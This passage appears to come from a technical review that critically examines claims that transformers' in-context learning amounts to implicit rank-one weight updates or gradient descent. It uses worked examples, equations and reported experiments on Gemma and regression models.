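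*In-Context Learning Demystified?* (Innocenti, 2025), an early commentary, called the derivation "remarkably simple". The derivation works for any layer that can take a vector either alone or with a context, including a recurrent one such as an LSTM. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) gives a more general form, in which $z$ and $z_C$ are the MLP's inputs without and with context. The algebra works for any two vectors as long as the first isn't zero, so $z_C$ could come from a misleading prompt or a random number generator. The identity therefore also holds for untrained networks, as does Dai and colleagues' dual form.

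### Skip connections and modern models

A standard block also adds the MLP's input to its output through a skip connection. In the example, the new matrix corrects the MLP's output, but the skip connection still carries $(1,0)$ instead of $(1,1)$. Dherin and colleagues make up the difference by adding $(0,1)$ to the MLP's final bias.

The first version of *Learning without training* placed the skip connection slightly differently than standard transformers do. Innocenti and Achour noticed that the MLP's input lacked the original token vector, and derived updates for the standard arrangement. Their version covers every token position, every block, and layer normalization. It matched the outputs of a five-layer transformer they had trained on regression. The latest version of *Learning without training* also covers stacks of blocks. Once the first block gives the right output, the second block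 receives the right input and can have its own update, and so on through the last block.

Many current language models have no biases to absorb the difference. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the result to such models, including Gemma, Llama and Falcon. In Gemma, they change two input matrices and a vector of scaling factors that multiplies the MLP's output entry by entry. The scaling factors can need to be very large. For example, raising the output by 0.5 in an entry where the MLP produces 0.001 requires raising the factor by 500.

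They tested the method on a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights, using a prompt for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each new token, they recalculated the weights to absorb the prompt and the words written so far. With 32-bit numbers, the changed model without the prompt always chose the same token as the original model with it. With less precise 16-bit numbers, their choices matched for 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a numerically more stable version of the update raised this to 100 per cent. The method also worked with images in the prompt and on a Falcon model.

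These tests confirm that the algebra holds in real language models despite rounding errors. They can't test whether the models learn by changing weights, because the formula would also fit a model that ignored its examples. In that case, $z_C$ would equal $z$ and the update would be zero.

The procedure also can't replace the computation it describes, because it must first run the original model on the full prompt and record each layer's output to calculate the weight change. Goldwaser and colleagues add that, in theory, changing only the last layer would be enough, though this causes practical problems. An exact match therefore doesn't show in which layers the model uses the examples.

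### Tokens as training steps

Dherin and colleagues go on to describe the prompt as a sequence of training steps. They keep the query fixed and add the context tokens one at a time. If $z_i$ is the attention output after $i$ tokens and $z_0$ is the output with none, the formula gives a series of matrices

$$W_i=W_0+\frac{W_0(z_i-z_0)\,z_0^{\top}}{\lVert z_0\rVert^2}.$$

The step from one matrix to the next has the form of online gradient descent, with tokens in place of training examples:

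$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad h=\frac{1}{\lVert z_0\rVert^2},$$

$$L_i(W)=\mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W),\qquad \Delta_i=W_0(z_i-z_{i+1})\,z_0^{\top}.$$

The trace here is the sum of the entries of $\Delta_i$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $W$. The gradient of this loss is $\Delta_i$, so the equation is correct.

The loss is built from the change that the next token makes to the attention output, so its gradient reproduces that change. The loss contains no target or prediction error, and it doesn't depend on whether the token brings the model closer to the right answer.

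To see this, suppose that three tokens move the attention output in the example from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.6)$, then $(1,0.9)$, then $(1,1)$. Only the lower left entry of the matrix changes, and the step size is 1. Suppose also that a value of 0.5 in that entry would give the right answer.

| Token | Entry after the step | Loss before the step | Loss after the step | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
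| First | 0.6 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.9 | −0.18 | −0.27 | 0.4 |
| Third | 1.0 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.5 |

Each step lowers its own loss, but the second and third steps move the model further from the right answer. The loss function also changes between steps, so its value jumps from −0.36 to −0.18 with no change in the weights. With squared error, the gradient would reverse once the entry passed 0.5.

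Any sequence of matrices can be written as gradient descent in this way. If the weights move from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$, the loss $\mathrm{trace}((W_i-W_{i+1})^{\top}W)$ with a step size of 1 reproduces the move, even if both matrices are random. This loss, like the inner-product loss that reproduces linear attention, is linear in the weights and has no minimum. In a remark in the latest version of their paper, Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form is algebraic.

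They also describe a second way of absorbing a prompt. It removes the tokens one at a time and changes the weights after each removal so that the output for the query stays the same throughout. The total change is then a product of matrices:

$$W_n=W_0(I+h_1A_1)(I+h_2A_2)\cdots(I+h_nA_n),$$

where $A_i$ depends on the effect of token $i$ and $h_i$ is a step size. This is just as exact as the first sequence, but the original version of the paper says that gradient updates can't represent it in general. That is right if the loss has to be fixed independently of the current weights. If we may construct a new loss after seeing each step, as in the first sequence, this one becomes gradient descent too.

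### The regression experiments

The experiments in *Learning without training* use transformers trained on linear regression with two inputs. In the original version, Dherin and colleagues trained a single block without a skip connection around the MLP. They compared its loss on full prompts with its loss when it used the changed weights and received only the query. The two losses agreed closely throughout training, as the theorem requires. The revised paper runs this check on a ten-block network with up to a hundred examples per prompt.

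Another experiment measured how much the update changed with each additional example. On average over 100 trials, the changes shrank towards zero as the prompt grew, which Dherin and colleagues compare to gradient descent approaching a solution. A simpler explanation is that softmax attention takes a weighted average, and a new item changes an average less when it already includes many items. If the weights are equal, a tenth item moves the average of the first nine by a tenth of its distance from that average. The updates would therefore shrink for most long prompts, whether or not the model was learning a task. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses the theorem to study edits to prompts, assumes a similar decline and does not link it to learning from examples.

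The third experiment compares the updates with real fine-tuning. For a regression task the model had not been trained on, Dherin and colleagues took one step of gradient descent on each example, in prompt order, and changed only the MLP's weight matrix. They then tested the fine-tuned model on a query without examples. As the number of examples grew, its loss fell in a similar but not identical way to the loss with the formula's weights. For the revised version, they tuned the learning rate to make the comparison fairer.

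By the theorem, however, the model with the formula's weights has the same loss as the original model with the examples in its prompt. The experiment therefore compares ordinary prompting with ordinary fine-tuning. Both improve with more examples, but so would ridge regression. Evidence for the gradient-descent account would have to show that the two methods agree on individual queries, including those where both are wrong.

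### One update for each query

Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence requires one set of updated weights to work for every query. The formula doesn't provide one, because both $z$ and $z_C$ depend on the query.

We can see the problem by adding two queries to the worked example. Suppose the examples in the prompt add $(0,1)$ to the MLP's input for all three queries. The table shows what happens if we apply the first query's update to the other two. The last column uses a single compromise matrix, explained below.

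| MLP input without examples | With examples | With the first query's update | With the compromise matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1.2) |

The first query's update gives the second query no correction and the third twice the correction it needs. No other matrix could fit all three, because the third query is twice the first but needs the same correction, and doubling a matrix's input doubles its output. Adding $(0,1)$ to the first layer's bias would work here, but only because the prompt shifts every query by the same amount.

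A learned model can be reused from one query to the next. For example, a regression fitted to (1, 2) and (2, 4) has the weight 2 and can answer any query without using the examples again. The formula's weights describe the prompt's effect on only one query. They can't be relied on for the next, which requires another pass over the full prompt to find $z_C$.

In one passage, the latest version of *Learning without training* says that the adjusted transformer gives the same outputs "on new inputs" as the original gives with the examples. This is true only if the adjustment is recalculated for each input. Dherin and colleagues also say that *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) proves that standard attention weights can't absorb a context exactly without additional bias terms. They contrast this with MLP weights, which they say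 can. But the change to the MLP weights also has to be recalculated from the prompt for every query, so the prompt is still needed.

The conversion also works in the other direction. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) converts a change of weights, for a particular input, into an adjustment of the model's internal outputs that leaves the weights alone. The adjusted models were almost exactly as accurate as those with changed weights. For a given input, then, one can describe the same effect as a change of weights or as a change in the vectors passing through fixed weights, and the latter is what actually happens when an ordinary transformer learns in context.

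### Combining the updates into one

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a fixed change that works for many queries. They take a set of sample inputs, calculate the effect of the prompt on each, and find the matrix $M$ that comes closest to reproducing all of them:

$$\min_M\sum_i\lVert Mz_i-W\delta_i\rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is now the MLP's input for sample $i$ without the prompt, and $\delta_i$ is the difference the prompt makes to it. The compromise matrix in the table is the solution for the three queries there. They also average the differences $\delta_i$ to obtain a fixed change to the bias.

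They tested the method on the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, with prompts that contained an instruction or a small invented dictionary.

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt (%) | Accuracy with fixed changed weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100 | 100 |
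| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

For addition and multiplication, ten sample inputs were enough to match the prompt. On the dictionaries, accuracy dropped considerably when the questions used different wording from the samples, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

These fixed weights count as a learned model because they are also used for queries that were not among the samples. But a program outside the transformer fitted them by ridge regression, with the prompted model's internal vectors as targets. The loss therefore measures error relative to the prompted model, not the right answers. The results show that a fixed change of weights can imitate some prompts well, but they don't show that the transformer computes such a change when it reads the prompt.

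*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gets fixed weight updates in another way, by having language models write them. With no examples in the prompt, the updated models did about as well as the original with eight. Several procedures can therefore produce weights that replace examples in the prompt, so the existence of such weights isn't evidence for gradient descent over the others.

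### How much the researchers claim

Dherin and colleagues suggested in their first version that this mechanism "may be the reason why LLMs can learn in context". They acknowledged that the theorem covered only a single block and only the first generated token. The extension to stacks of blocks removes the first limitation. In the latest version, they describe rank-one updates as "the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning". The theorem doesn't establish this strong claim, because it would also hold for a transformer that learned nothing from its prompt.

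Goldwaser and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, are more careful here. They say that their updates apply to one token at a time and don't produce a weight change that replaces the prompt for every query, and that being able to compress a prompt into weights doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm. They also maintain that the updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements", because one can write them as gradient steps on a trace loss. But that loss comes from the same rearrangement, so it adds no evidence.

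A stronger test would fix the updated weights after the model has read the examples and before anyone chooses the query. The weights would have to come from a loss that measures error on those examples and predict the prompted model's answers to many new queries. An untrained network passes the theorem's test but should fail this one.
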